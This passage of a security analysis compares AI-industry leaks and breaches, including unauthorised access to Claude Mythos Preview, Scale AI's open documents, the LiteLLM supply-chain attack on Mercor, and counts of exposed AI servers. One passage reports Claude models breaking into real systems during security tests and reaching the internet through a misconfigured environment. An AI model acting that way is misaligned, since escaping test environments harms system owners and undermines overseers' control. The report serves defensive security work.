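| Can the developer end it? | Yes, by closing the account or shutting down the model | No |
| Can the developer see the use? | Yes, if it keeps records and checks them | No |
| Can the user remove trained refusals? | Usually not, unless the developer allows fine-tuning | Yes |
| Does the user need powerful hardware? | No | Yes, for a large model |
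| Does the user keep the answers? | Yes | Yes |

Hosted access can even be more convenient than stolen weights for someone who wants to do harm quickly. The Mythos group didn't have to buy expensive chips or work out how to run an enormous model. With stolen weights, they might have spent those two weeks trying to get the model to work.

Closing an account also doesn't undo what someone has already done with the model. Suppose an intruder had asked Mythos to look for flaws in a hospital's software and it had found one. Even if Anthropic had shut the intruder out the next day, the intruder could have used the flaw until the hospital installed a fix. A short period of unauthorised access to a model with these abilities might be enough to cause serious damage.

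The developer's advantage also depends on noticing unauthorized access. Bloomberg reported that the group used Mythos regularly for two weeks. In its statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it may have learned of the access from journalists. Activity under a contractor's login could have looked like ordinary testing. Anthropic could still review any records of what the group had asked the model.

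### Basic mistakes or well-chosen priorities

Many commentators thought these events reflected badly on a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Ghaffary and Anderson wrote in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that the leak raised questions about the security of a developer that had built its brand on safety. IANS Research thought that calling the leak a packaging error did little to reduce the damage to Anthropic's business. In *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, Tom's Hardware asked how well the company could protect its customers' data.

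The two March incidents came to light five days apart. Both resulted from default settings that Anthropic could have changed in minutes, and one repeated an old mistake. Neither required a skilled attacker. It is reasonable to expect better from a company that was about to announce a model it considered too dangerous to release.

A more favourable reading is that Anthropic protected what mattered most. Blog drafts are meant to be published, and customers already had the Claude Code program on their computers. A sensible company spends more on guarding its weights and customer records than its website images. Anthropic said that neither March incident exposed customer data, and Nolan reported that the source code leak did not expose Claude's weights.

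But the March incidents didn't test the stronger protections. A website database and an npm package would not normally contain a checkpoint, so the absence of one is little evidence of how well Anthropic stored its weights. The favourable reading also fits the Mythos incident badly, because access to that model was one of the things Anthropic had tried hardest to restrict, and the restriction reportedly failed on the first day.

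Later events in 2026 gave some support to each side. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discussed several incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In three of them, the models reached the internet because of a wrong setting in another company's test environment. Anthropic wrote that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security", as well as faults in the models' behaviour. As with the Mythos access, part of the problem was in an environment that an outside company ran for Anthropic.

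In October, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers had not accessed customers' conversations, source code or model weights. This is better evidence for the favourable reading than anything from March, because someone had got inside. It would be stronger if Anthropic had said whether the researchers tried to reach the weights.

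## Training material exposed through suppliers, 2025 and 2026

AI developers buy much of their most carefully made training data from outside companies, some of which work for several competing developers. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that one supplier, Scale AI, shared files in a way that left clients' training documents open to anyone with the link. Another supplier, Mercor, had data stolen. It confirmed the breach in spring 2026, after criminals planted malicious code in software it used.

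### What developers buy

After pre-training, developers pay people to show a model what a good answer looks like. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid companies like Scale billions of dollars for this work, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Many of the workers are now doctors, lawyers and engineers. Malone (2026) reported in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms such as Mercor offer them $100 an hour or more.

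The simplest product is an expert's answer to a question, which the model learns to imitate. Developers also buy grading rules, known as rubrics. A doctor might write one for a question about how much of a painkiller is safe to take. An answer earns four points for stating the correct maximum dose, three for asking about liver disease and three for warning that other medicines contain the same drug. The model writes four answers, which a grading program scores at 3, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 5, so training adjusts the weights to make the ten-point answer more likely and the others less likely. The developer can reuse the rubric on thousands of new answers without paying the doctor again.

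Suppliers also design tasks for AI agents, models that do work by operating software. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

This material is more revealing than web pages. A company that orders thousands of tax questions probably has a model that is bad at tax, and its rubrics show what it wants the model to do instead. A rival might also learn about a product before its release, or find a way to break down a hard task that is new to it.

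### Scale AI's open documents

*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 Google Docs that Scale used to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Anyone with a document's link could read it, and some documents were marked "confidential".

The files included at least seven confidential Google manuals, which described faults in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and contained instructions for contractors on how to address them. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech. The xAI documents described at least ten projects, including one that used 700 prompts to improve the model's conversation. Scale had tried to hide some clients' identities, but some of the files still had Google's branding.

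Other spreadsheets listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". The exposure could harm workers who had no say in how Scale shared its files.

Outsiders could also edit some of the documents. A stranger who changed a grading rule might have led contractors to reward bad answers, and Scale would then have sold the results to its client. Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so Scale could have restored the text once someone noticed, but it would have been harder to find every answer graded under the altered rule. Nobody has reported any such tampering.

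Scale said it was investigating and had "disabled any user's ability to publicly share documents" from the systems it managed. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond. Scale's fix suggests that an administrator could have prevented the problem with one company-wide setting. Scale probably left public sharing on because sending a link is easier than adding and removing thousands of contractors one by one. With 85 documents open, this looks more like a habit that managers tolerated than one person's mistake.

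Google and Microsoft were reportedly backing away from Scale at about this time, but the exposed documents may have had little to do with it. Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale, which gave Meta's competitors a good reason to move their confidential work to other suppliers. OpenAI had already been winding down its work with Scale for months.

### How the tampered release reached Mercor

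LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Programmers install it from PyPI, a public registry for Python packages. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March 2026 and of LiteLLM to 24 March, and links both to a campaign by a group called TeamPCP.

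*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how a tampered version of Trivy led to the compromise of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's automated release system downloaded Trivy without requiring a particular version, so it picked up the tampered one. The system also kept long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM in an environment that every step shared, so Trivy could read them even though it did not need them. The attackers used these passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

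The malicious code searched the user's computer for cloud logins, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Version 1.82.8 was worse because its code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM.

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, a figure several news outlets repeated. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, during which people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI's figure is more believable, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would mean almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM's usual rate was about 1,700 a minute for all versions together.

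Mercor told its staff on 31 March that the incident had affected its systems "along with thousands of other organizations worldwide". SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge a breach from the campaign. Mercor has not explained what happened between the download and the theft. Probably, one of its machines installed a tampered version, the malicious code sent out that machine's logins, and somebody used them to get into Mercor's storage.

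### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, that it had contained the incident and that outside experts were investigating. A group using the name Lapsus$ offered to sell what it claimed was as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

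The group published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The samples suggest that the group had obtained some data, but they don't show how much. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reported that Mercor declined to say whether the incident was connected to the group's claims, or whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

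The Next Web reported the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding. But TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), published two days later, said that Mercor had not validated the claim. Court filings repeat the figure without adding much support. In *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld, which filed one of the suits, attributes the "several terabytes" to public reporting and allegations in the litigation.

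It is even less certain that the thieves got AI developers' training material. None of the three large categories in the claimed haul is client data, though the source code or Slack messages could well contain some. The Next Web suggested that the hackers may have taken the blueprints for leading models. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) was more cautious, saying it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor.

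The identity of the sellers is also doubtful. Many criminal groups now borrow the Lapsus$ name, and Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, told WIRED that nothing connected the posts to the original gang.

### Meta, OpenAI and the lawsuits

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two people who spoke to WIRED. One of the affected projects, Chordus, taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. Contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours, so some people whose personal data the breach may have exposed also lost their income. The pause was still in force in July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on Mercor's finances.

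OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. It said the incident did not affect its users' data. OpenAI does not appear to have published any findings, but it evidently remained a customer, as *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July.

Contractors began suing Mercor almost at once. The first suit, filed in California on 1 April, alleged that the company's poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. compliancehub.wiki (2026) counted five suits within a week, in federal courts in California and Texas. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* put the number at seven or more by 23 April. Bindley (2026) reports in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* that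 the data at issue allegedly include recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. No ruling or settlement appears to be public.

The breach did not do Mercor lasting commercial damage. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025, and in November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of a year earlier. Losing Meta's business must have hurt Mercor, but other developers' demand for experts more than made up for it.

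### Practices that would have limited the loss

Thieves used malicious code to take Mercor's data, but ordinary precautions by LiteLLM and its users could have stopped the attack at several points.

The easiest precaution is to fix the version of every package. A lock file lists exact versions with a hash of each, and the installer rejects anything else. It also covers packages that other packages depend on, so it protects companies that installed LiteLLM without choosing it. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. A lock file would have protected those users unless they updated it that morning.

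A waiting period covers that gap. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore packages less than, for example, three days old. Even one day would have been enough to avoid the tampered LiteLLM. But urgent security fixes also arrive late unless someone makes an exception for them. And if everybody waited, fewer users would encounter and report malicious code. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM. The delay would still be useful, though, because security researchers also scan new packages.

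Credentials should give as little access as possible and expire soon. LiteLLM could have given its publishing password only to the step that published releases, or replaced it with a token that lasted a few minutes. Mercor has not said which logins it lost, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have helped to limit their access. With a login that opened only one database, the thieves would have had to find another way into the rest of the company's storage.

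LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, shows why an exposed key needs to be revoked even after the file containing it is removed. In May, the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Five months later, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and publish another malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

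By then LiteLLM had rebuilt its release system to correct the weaknesses behind the March attack. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image used fixed versions. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the October attacker published a malicious image too, so using a fixed version protected customers only if the version they chose was clean.

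The attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the October upload. Logins that lasted an hour would mostly have expired by then, though a thief who automated the next step could have used them in time. No organisation has confirmed a breach from the October release. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, but the October attacker is still unidentified.

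A supplier with competing clients should also keep each client's material in a separate account with its own keys, so that one stolen login does not expose all of it. Mercor has not said whether it did this. A developer could go further and keep the documents on its own servers, where contractors would log in to work on them. The developer could then see who was reading what and end the access itself, but giving thousands of outsiders a login to its systems would create another risk.

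### What the material is worth compared with weights

The price AI companies pay for this material gives some idea of its value. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of that, roughly $560 million, came from companies that build AI models. The $560 million is several times the reported cost of training GPT-4, but it paid for many projects, and a thief would be unlikely to get more than a few of them.

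Experts paid $100 an hour would earn $2 million for 10,000 tasks that take two hours each. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, so the client's bill would be about $3 million. If each task and its rubric take up 10 kilobytes of text, the whole set is 100 megabytes and could be copied in less than a second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A company might notice someone copying a terabyte of weights, but it would have little chance of noticing a transfer this small.

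The material could save money and time for a rival AI developer that already has a capable model, but much of it goes out of date. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, more than a year before Business Insider read the manuals about Bard's faults. A rival with money could legally hire similar experts, perhaps through the same supplier, without risking a lawsuit over stolen data. A well-designed rubric or practice environment probably keeps its value longer than a list of one model's mistakes, because a rival can adapt the idea to its own model.

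Leaked test questions, by contrast, harm their owner even if no rival gains anything. Once a model has trained on the answers, a high score no longer shows that it can do the work. The developer has to pay for new questions but may not realize it needs them.

Criminals have less use for grading rules, although rules about refusals could show them which requests a model is likely to answer. They would get more from the passwords, identity documents and project details stored with the rules, as the group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview reportedly did.

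Model weights are far more useful than rubrics to someone who wants to cause mass harm but has no AI laboratory, because weights work without further training. The exception would be material that a reader could use to cause harm without a model, such as virologists' answers about making a pathogen more contagious. A supplier holding such documents would need to protect them.

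## What failed in each case, and who could have prevented it

The table compares nine incidents, grouped by cause. In the first two, recipients passed on LLaMA and miqu. Wrong settings or packages caused the next four, and failures at suppliers caused the last three.

| Case | What got out | Who held it | What failed | How long it was open | Who noticed | Could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
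| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Approved researchers | Someone with a recipient's link posted the files | Meta's link worked until two hours after a researcher publicised it | Forum users | No |
| miqu, 2024 | Quantised weights | A customer of Mistral | The customer's employee posted the files | Still online 14 months later | Forum users | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Weights | Unknown | Apparently, a repository left public | About a day before release | Forum users | No, but Meta was about to publish them |
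| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Passwords, messages and other private files | Microsoft | A link opened a whole storage account | Up to 1,069 days | Wiz | Access only |
| Anthropic's drafts, 2026 | Almost 3,000 website files | Anthropic | Files were public by default | Perhaps 13 days for the Mythos draft | Journalists and outside researchers | Access only |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Anthropic | The package included a source map | Hours | An intern at another company | No |
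| Scale AI, 2025 | Clients' training documents | Scale | Anyone with a link could read them | Unknown | Journalists | Access only |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model, without its weights | Anthropic, through a vendor | A contractor's login reached a model it should not have | At least two weeks | Apparently journalists | Access only |
| Mercor, 2026 | Company and contractor data, amount unconfirmed | Mercor | Tampered software, then probably stolen logins | About 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, or 2.5 hours according to PyPI, for the software; unknown for Mercor's data | Unknown | No |

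In eight of these cases, outsiders seem to have reported the exposure before the owner did. Microsoft's scanner had found the storage link, but the alert was marked as a false positive. This pattern probably makes companies look worse than they are, since a company that finds its own open link can close it without telling anyone.

The grouping is rough. Llama 3.1 405B belongs with the cases caused by wrong settings only if NewBeeNLP was right that the repository's owner failed to make it private in time. Scale's documents were also open because of a setting, but its clients couldn't see or change it, so for them the problem was the supplier.

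### Six precautions and what they would have changed

The next table shows what six ordinary precautions would probably have done. If a case is missing from a row, that precaution would have made little difference to it.

| Precaution | Would probably have prevented | Would have shortened or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Private by default | Anthropic's drafts, Scale, perhaps Llama 3.1 405B | – |
| Narrow and expiring access | Microsoft, Mythos Preview | LLaMA, perhaps Mercor |
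| A separate store for public files | Microsoft, Anthropic's drafts | – |
| A check of package contents | Claude Code | – |
| Follow-up of scanner alerts | – | Microsoft |
| Marked copies | Perhaps LLaMA | – |

A private default would have helped most with Anthropic's website files. Security professionals quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, thought the company had forgotten to restrict some documents. A private default would have kept those documents hidden even if the company forgot. Scale could have got the same protection by switching off public links for all its staff from the start. Microsoft's storage account was already private, but the link let strangers in anyway.

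In Microsoft's case, narrow access would have protected the files far better than an early expiry date, though security guides often recommend the two together. Narrow access would have kept the private files closed for as long as the link lasted. If the researchers had kept the broad access but let their first link expire instead of renewing it, the exposure would have been 59% shorter but would still have lasted more than a year.

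Intruders may find exposed storage quickly. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) set up 35 poorly protected Amazon cloud storage folders as decoys, and uninvited traffic arrived within 24 hours. In another decoy experiment, *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), intruders downloaded files, deleted some and uploaded malicious programs. In eight cases, they used login instructions found in a decoy to try to get into a server. Microsoft's link was better hidden, but even a month gives people plenty of time to look for it.

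Narrow access would also have protected Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, the group guessed its address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Cable and colleagues had already shown that obscure names are weak protection. Their program learned how people name storage folders and found 2.7 times more public ones than an earlier method. Vulnerable folders were also twice as likely as other public folders to have hard-to-guess names, perhaps because their owners thought the name was enough protection.

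A single-use link would only have slowed the LLaMA leak, and outsiders can't tell to what extent tighter logins would have limited the theft from Mercor.

Storing public files separately protects the private ones even when someone shares a link that grants too much access. If Microsoft's researchers had kept the models in a separate storage account, a link with full control would not have exposed any private files, though a stranger could still have replaced the models with malicious ones. Anthropic could have kept drafts in a different database from its published pages. Someone would then have to move each file on publication day, and moving it too early would still expose it, which may be roughly how Llama 3.1 405B leaked.

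An automatic check of the package would have stopped the Claude Code leak. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a program that inspects a package just before publication and blocks it if, for example, it contains a source map with the original code inside. When Xie tested the program on a replica of the faulty package, it raised ten warnings, two of them critical. Checking the code when programmers save it to the company's repository would have missed the problem, because the build process creates the source map afterwards.

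Xie's test was easy because the eight sample projects were artificial, with planted faults. As Xie acknowledges, the program's perfect detection rate doesn't show how it would do on real software. The program also gave two false alarms alongside 17 correct detections. That is tolerable in a small test, but people who see many false alarms may start dismissing real ones.

Companies can use the same kind of barrier to enforce other steps required before a release. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, but other people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again. The researchers had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. A release system that blocked publication without a test result would have prevented this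 with little effort.

Following up on the scanner's alert could have shortened Microsoft's exposure. It also matters who receives an alert. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a key on an xAI employee's GitHub page let anyone use at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for such keys, sends automatic alerts to the affected users. If an employee who published a key overlooks the alert, their employer may never hear about it. Alerts also have to arrive quickly. Amazon took four months to warn Cable and colleagues about decoys that strangers had found in a day.

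A watermark in each copy might have deterred whoever posted LLaMA, if they had known it was there. Mistral had watermarked miqu, and an employee of one of its customers posted it anyway. None of the six precautions would clearly have stopped that leak, because the customer already had a copy of the files.

### Engineers, tool owners and executives

Responsibility for these leaks is divided among the engineer doing the work, the team that owns the tool and its defaults, and the executives who decide what to share and how much to spend on security. Each one's power to prevent a leak varied a lot from case to case.

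Meta's executives were in the best position to prevent the LLaMA leak. Engineers could not have made thousands of recipients trustworthy, and better download links would have delayed a leak only slightly. In their June 2023 letter, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley complained that Meta appeared not to have done "any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They also asked when Meta considered it necessary to give people full access despite the risk. Both are matters for the people who approve a release. Mistral's leaders were in a similar position with miqu, though they had shared an old model with only a few customers.

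The researcher who created Microsoft's storage link could have chosen narrower settings in a few minutes. The Azure team could have protected every customer by blocking full-control links that last thirty years, or at least by asking users to confirm them. Executives could have paid for logging on every storage account. Wiz also recommended that security staff work closely with AI researchers and see more of what they do. An engineer can't arrange that alone, because managers in both departments have to agree.

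Whoever uploaded each of Anthropic's drafts could have marked it private, but Anthropic's web team could have closed the whole database to outsiders with one setting. The company that made the database could have chosen a safer default for all its customers. Scale's administrators could also have fixed its open links centrally, and its managers probably knew about the links.

The March 2026 Claude Code leak is harder to excuse because the same thing had happened in February 2025. The first time, the programmers may not have known that their tools could include the source code in the package. By the second, the team knew about the danger, and its managers had had 13 months to make time for an automatic check. Whoever prepared the faulty release could still have inspected the package, but the managers bore more of the responsibility.

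Two companies share responsibility for the Mythos access. The contractor apparently misused a login, the vendor ran the environment, and Anthropic chose the vendor and decided how to control access to the model. Lindner, the security officer who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, said companies need stricter limits on who can reach their most vital systems. The team that manages Anthropic's logins could have done much of that, provided executives accepted that outside testers would sometimes have to wait for permission.

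At Mercor, an engineer could have pinned the version of LiteLLM in one program, and the team that managed the company's software could have required pinned versions in every program. Executives at Mercor's clients could have required such precautions by contract. Nobody has publicly identified the owner of the Llama 3.1 405B repository, so the blame in that case can't be divided.

### What "human error" leaves out

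Anthropic blamed both of its March leaks on "human error". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a different explanation for the second in a post quoted in ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*. He wrote that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and comes from the process, the culture or the infrastructure. In this case, someone had to do part of the release by hand, and the team has since improved the automation. Both explanations can be true, because someone made a mistake at a step that should not have been manual.

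Cherny's view is close to that of James Reason, who studied how accidents happen. *It is time to talk about people* explains that Reason contrasted a "person approach", which blames whoever was closest to the error, with a "system approach", which looks at everything that contributed to it. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes even in the best organisations. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* argues that blaming individuals separates a mistake from its circumstances, which makes it hard to find and remove the conditions that led to it before someone else makes the same mistake.

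Reason also distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by people doing the work, from latent failures, such as bad management decisions or flawed design, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. In Microsoft's case, the active failure was choosing the wrong settings for the link. The latent failures, which dismissing the researcher would not have fixed, included keeping no list of links, setting no limit on how long they could last, and storing private backups beside public models.

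Defaults matter because they determine what happens when someone forgets to check a setting. Suppose a company uploads 3,000 private files and 3,000 public ones, and its staff forget to check the setting for one file in a hundred. If new files are public by default, the company exposes 30 private files, and nobody notices because the website looks normal. If new files are private by default, the same mistake leaves 30 public files missing from the website, and somebody will probably complain.

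There is some evidence that the design of a tool affects how often people get its settings wrong. Cable and colleagues studied storage at Amazon, Google and Alibaba and found that security problems were worst, and increasing, at Amazon. They pointed to the growing complexity of cloud companies' settings. It seems unlikely that Amazon's customers were simply more careless than Google's, though the two companies may have attracted different kinds of customers. The comparison dates from 2021 and may not hold now.

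Unrelated teams also keep making the same mistakes, which makes it reasonable to suspect the tools they use. Nolan mentions that in late 2025 Apple, which is famous for its secrecy, left debugging files active in its redesigned App Store, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. In another part of Microsoft, Trend Micro found SAS tokens that granted too much access.

Microsoft seems to have accepted part of this argument. In the same post where it denied any vulnerability in the SAS feature, it promised to keep building its security advice into the default settings for storage accounts. It would have had less reason to change the defaults if careless handling had been the whole problem.

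Most of the research behind the system approach comes from hospitals and industry, not software companies. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which applies the approach to engineering projects, reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes. This makes it plausible that the lessons also apply to exposures through a storage link or a software package, but it is not direct evidence.

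### The case for individual care

The system approach does not fit every case. Whoever posted LLaMA or miqu chose to do so, and calling that a system failure understates their responsibility. In Reason's best-known image, several barriers each have holes, like slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that this draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. The holes in the image also open and close at random, whereas a bad default stays in place until someone changes it.

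Investigators can also find what they expect to find. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that an investigator's model of accidents shapes the result. In a model from the 1930s, an accident was a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concerned the person involved, so people who used it tended to blame the person. Someone who starts with the system approach could make the opposite mistake and blame the tool, because no tool is perfect and an investigator can nearly always fault some feature of it.

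Automatic checks also have limits. A scanner finds only what someone has configured it to find, and a person has to decide what to do about a doubtful alert. When Microsoft's researchers renewed their link in October 2021, a colleague who reviewed it properly might have asked why the public needed permission to delete files. Paz, the researcher who commented on the Claude Code leak, told Nolan that large companies normally have several checks before a release, "like a vault requiring several keys to open". It makes sense for a person to do one of those checks.

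People catch many of their own mistakes. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes several brain mechanisms that deal with errors at different stages of an action, but it still concludes that systems should be designed to tolerate human error. Mistakes are probably easier to catch when people can see that something has gone wrong, as when a typist sees the wrong letter on the screen. Whoever made Microsoft's link saw no such sign, because the download worked.

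Asking staff to be careful also does little good if they have no time. *Tackling medication errors* lists common conditions that lead to mistakes, including time pressure, interruptions, multitasking and doing a task for the first time. An engineer preparing a major AI model for launch may face all four. The same paper argues that leaders create the culture that shapes how individuals behave. Executives who want careful work therefore have to let people delay a launch to check something.

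Xie is much more doubtful about human review, arguing that when AI writes most of the code and people barely read it, a rule that relies on human review "is not enforcement at all". The lead developer of Claude Code had said that the tool wrote all of their own contributions to it. This doesn't show that AI wrote the faulty packaging settings, and Anthropic blamed a person. But as AI writes more of these files, there will often be no engineer who chose a setting and can remember why.

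Human review is still worthwhile for a few decisions with serious consequences, such as giving an outsider a complete copy of a model's weights or creating a public link to an account that also holds private files. Two people can check each of these carefully, which would be impossible with 3,000 file settings.

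## How common such lapses are, and whether they must be reported

Nobody knows how often AI developers accidentally expose their weights, and no one appears to have published a count. Researchers have counted secrets that AI companies published by mistake and AI software that anyone on the internet can reach, both of which are easier to see from outside. Both are common, but neither is a good measure of how well companies protect their most capable models. Mandatory reports could provide better figures, but the laws in New York and California require a report of leaked weights only after someone has died or been injured.

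### Secrets that AI companies published

In late 2025, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Its *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the companies, excluding a few with no GitHub presence.

Wiz searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner. It looked through old versions of the code, deleted copies of projects, and logs from automated builds. It also identified people who probably worked for each company, partly from the accounts that followed it or contributed code, and searched their pages too. One company had a leak even though it had no public projects and just 14 known members on GitHub.

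The most serious finding concerned a company that did not let Wiz name it. A token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models on Hugging Face, and other keys exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz did not report that anyone had copied the models. Many of the 1,000 were probably experiments or old versions.

The 65% figure sounds worse than it is, because a company counts as leaking if one person has published one key. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of having published one. A company with 14 employees would have a 13% chance of at least one leak, and a company with 105 would have a 65% chance, even though about 99% of its staff would have made no mistake. Wiz described a few powerful keys but did not say how many of the others gave access to anything important.

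Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply. That may be more worrying than the 65%, since every large company will eventually publish a key by accident and needs a way to hear about it.

### AI software that anyone can reach

*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. About two-fifths of them ran n8n, a tool that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive. n8n stores the logins for those services, so an intruder could do real damage, but developers would not normally keep a checkpoint there. Censys also notes that exposure alone does not prove a server is vulnerable.

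In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that only 2% had an "HTTP authentication gate", which means the server demands a password before it sends anything. The share open to strangers was probably lower than the remaining 98%, because many programs send a web page first and ask for the password there.

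The Huazhong University of Science and Technology study *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 320,102 services running 15 kinds of AI software. The researchers then sent requests without a login to samples of most kinds. About 80% of the sampled servers running Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine, responded, compared with 0.5% of those running Open WebUI, a chat page that people often use with Ollama.

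Ollama has no built-in password check. A normal installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the official Docker version also accepts them from other machines, and many tutorials tell users to allow this. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year. For each of five known security flaws, fewer than 3% of the servers running an affected version had upgraded by the end.

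Other counts of Ollama servers differ greatly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* used scans by Censys. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, repeated a search that Cisco's security researchers had run on Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected machines.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | FOFA search | 155,423 |
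| Xu and colleagues | 25 April 2025 | Their own scan on one day | 16,821 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan search | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every address seen | About 175,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Year to 13 February 2026 | Every address seen | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | Their own scan on one day | 16,059 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |

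The totals for a whole year or 293 days are large because most servers stay open only briefly. In Xu and colleagues' data, half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26% appeared only once. A machine whose address changes is also counted more than once.

The two figures from April 2025 are harder to reconcile. FOFA lists services, and one machine can provide many of them. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single web domain that used only two addresses. FOFA may also list servers that have since closed, but that can't be the main explanation if 80% of the sample responded.

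The apparent jump on Shodan mostly reflects a change in what Shodan detects. Xu and colleagues counted at least about 10,000 open servers throughout that year, so Cisco's search must have missed roughly nine in ten.

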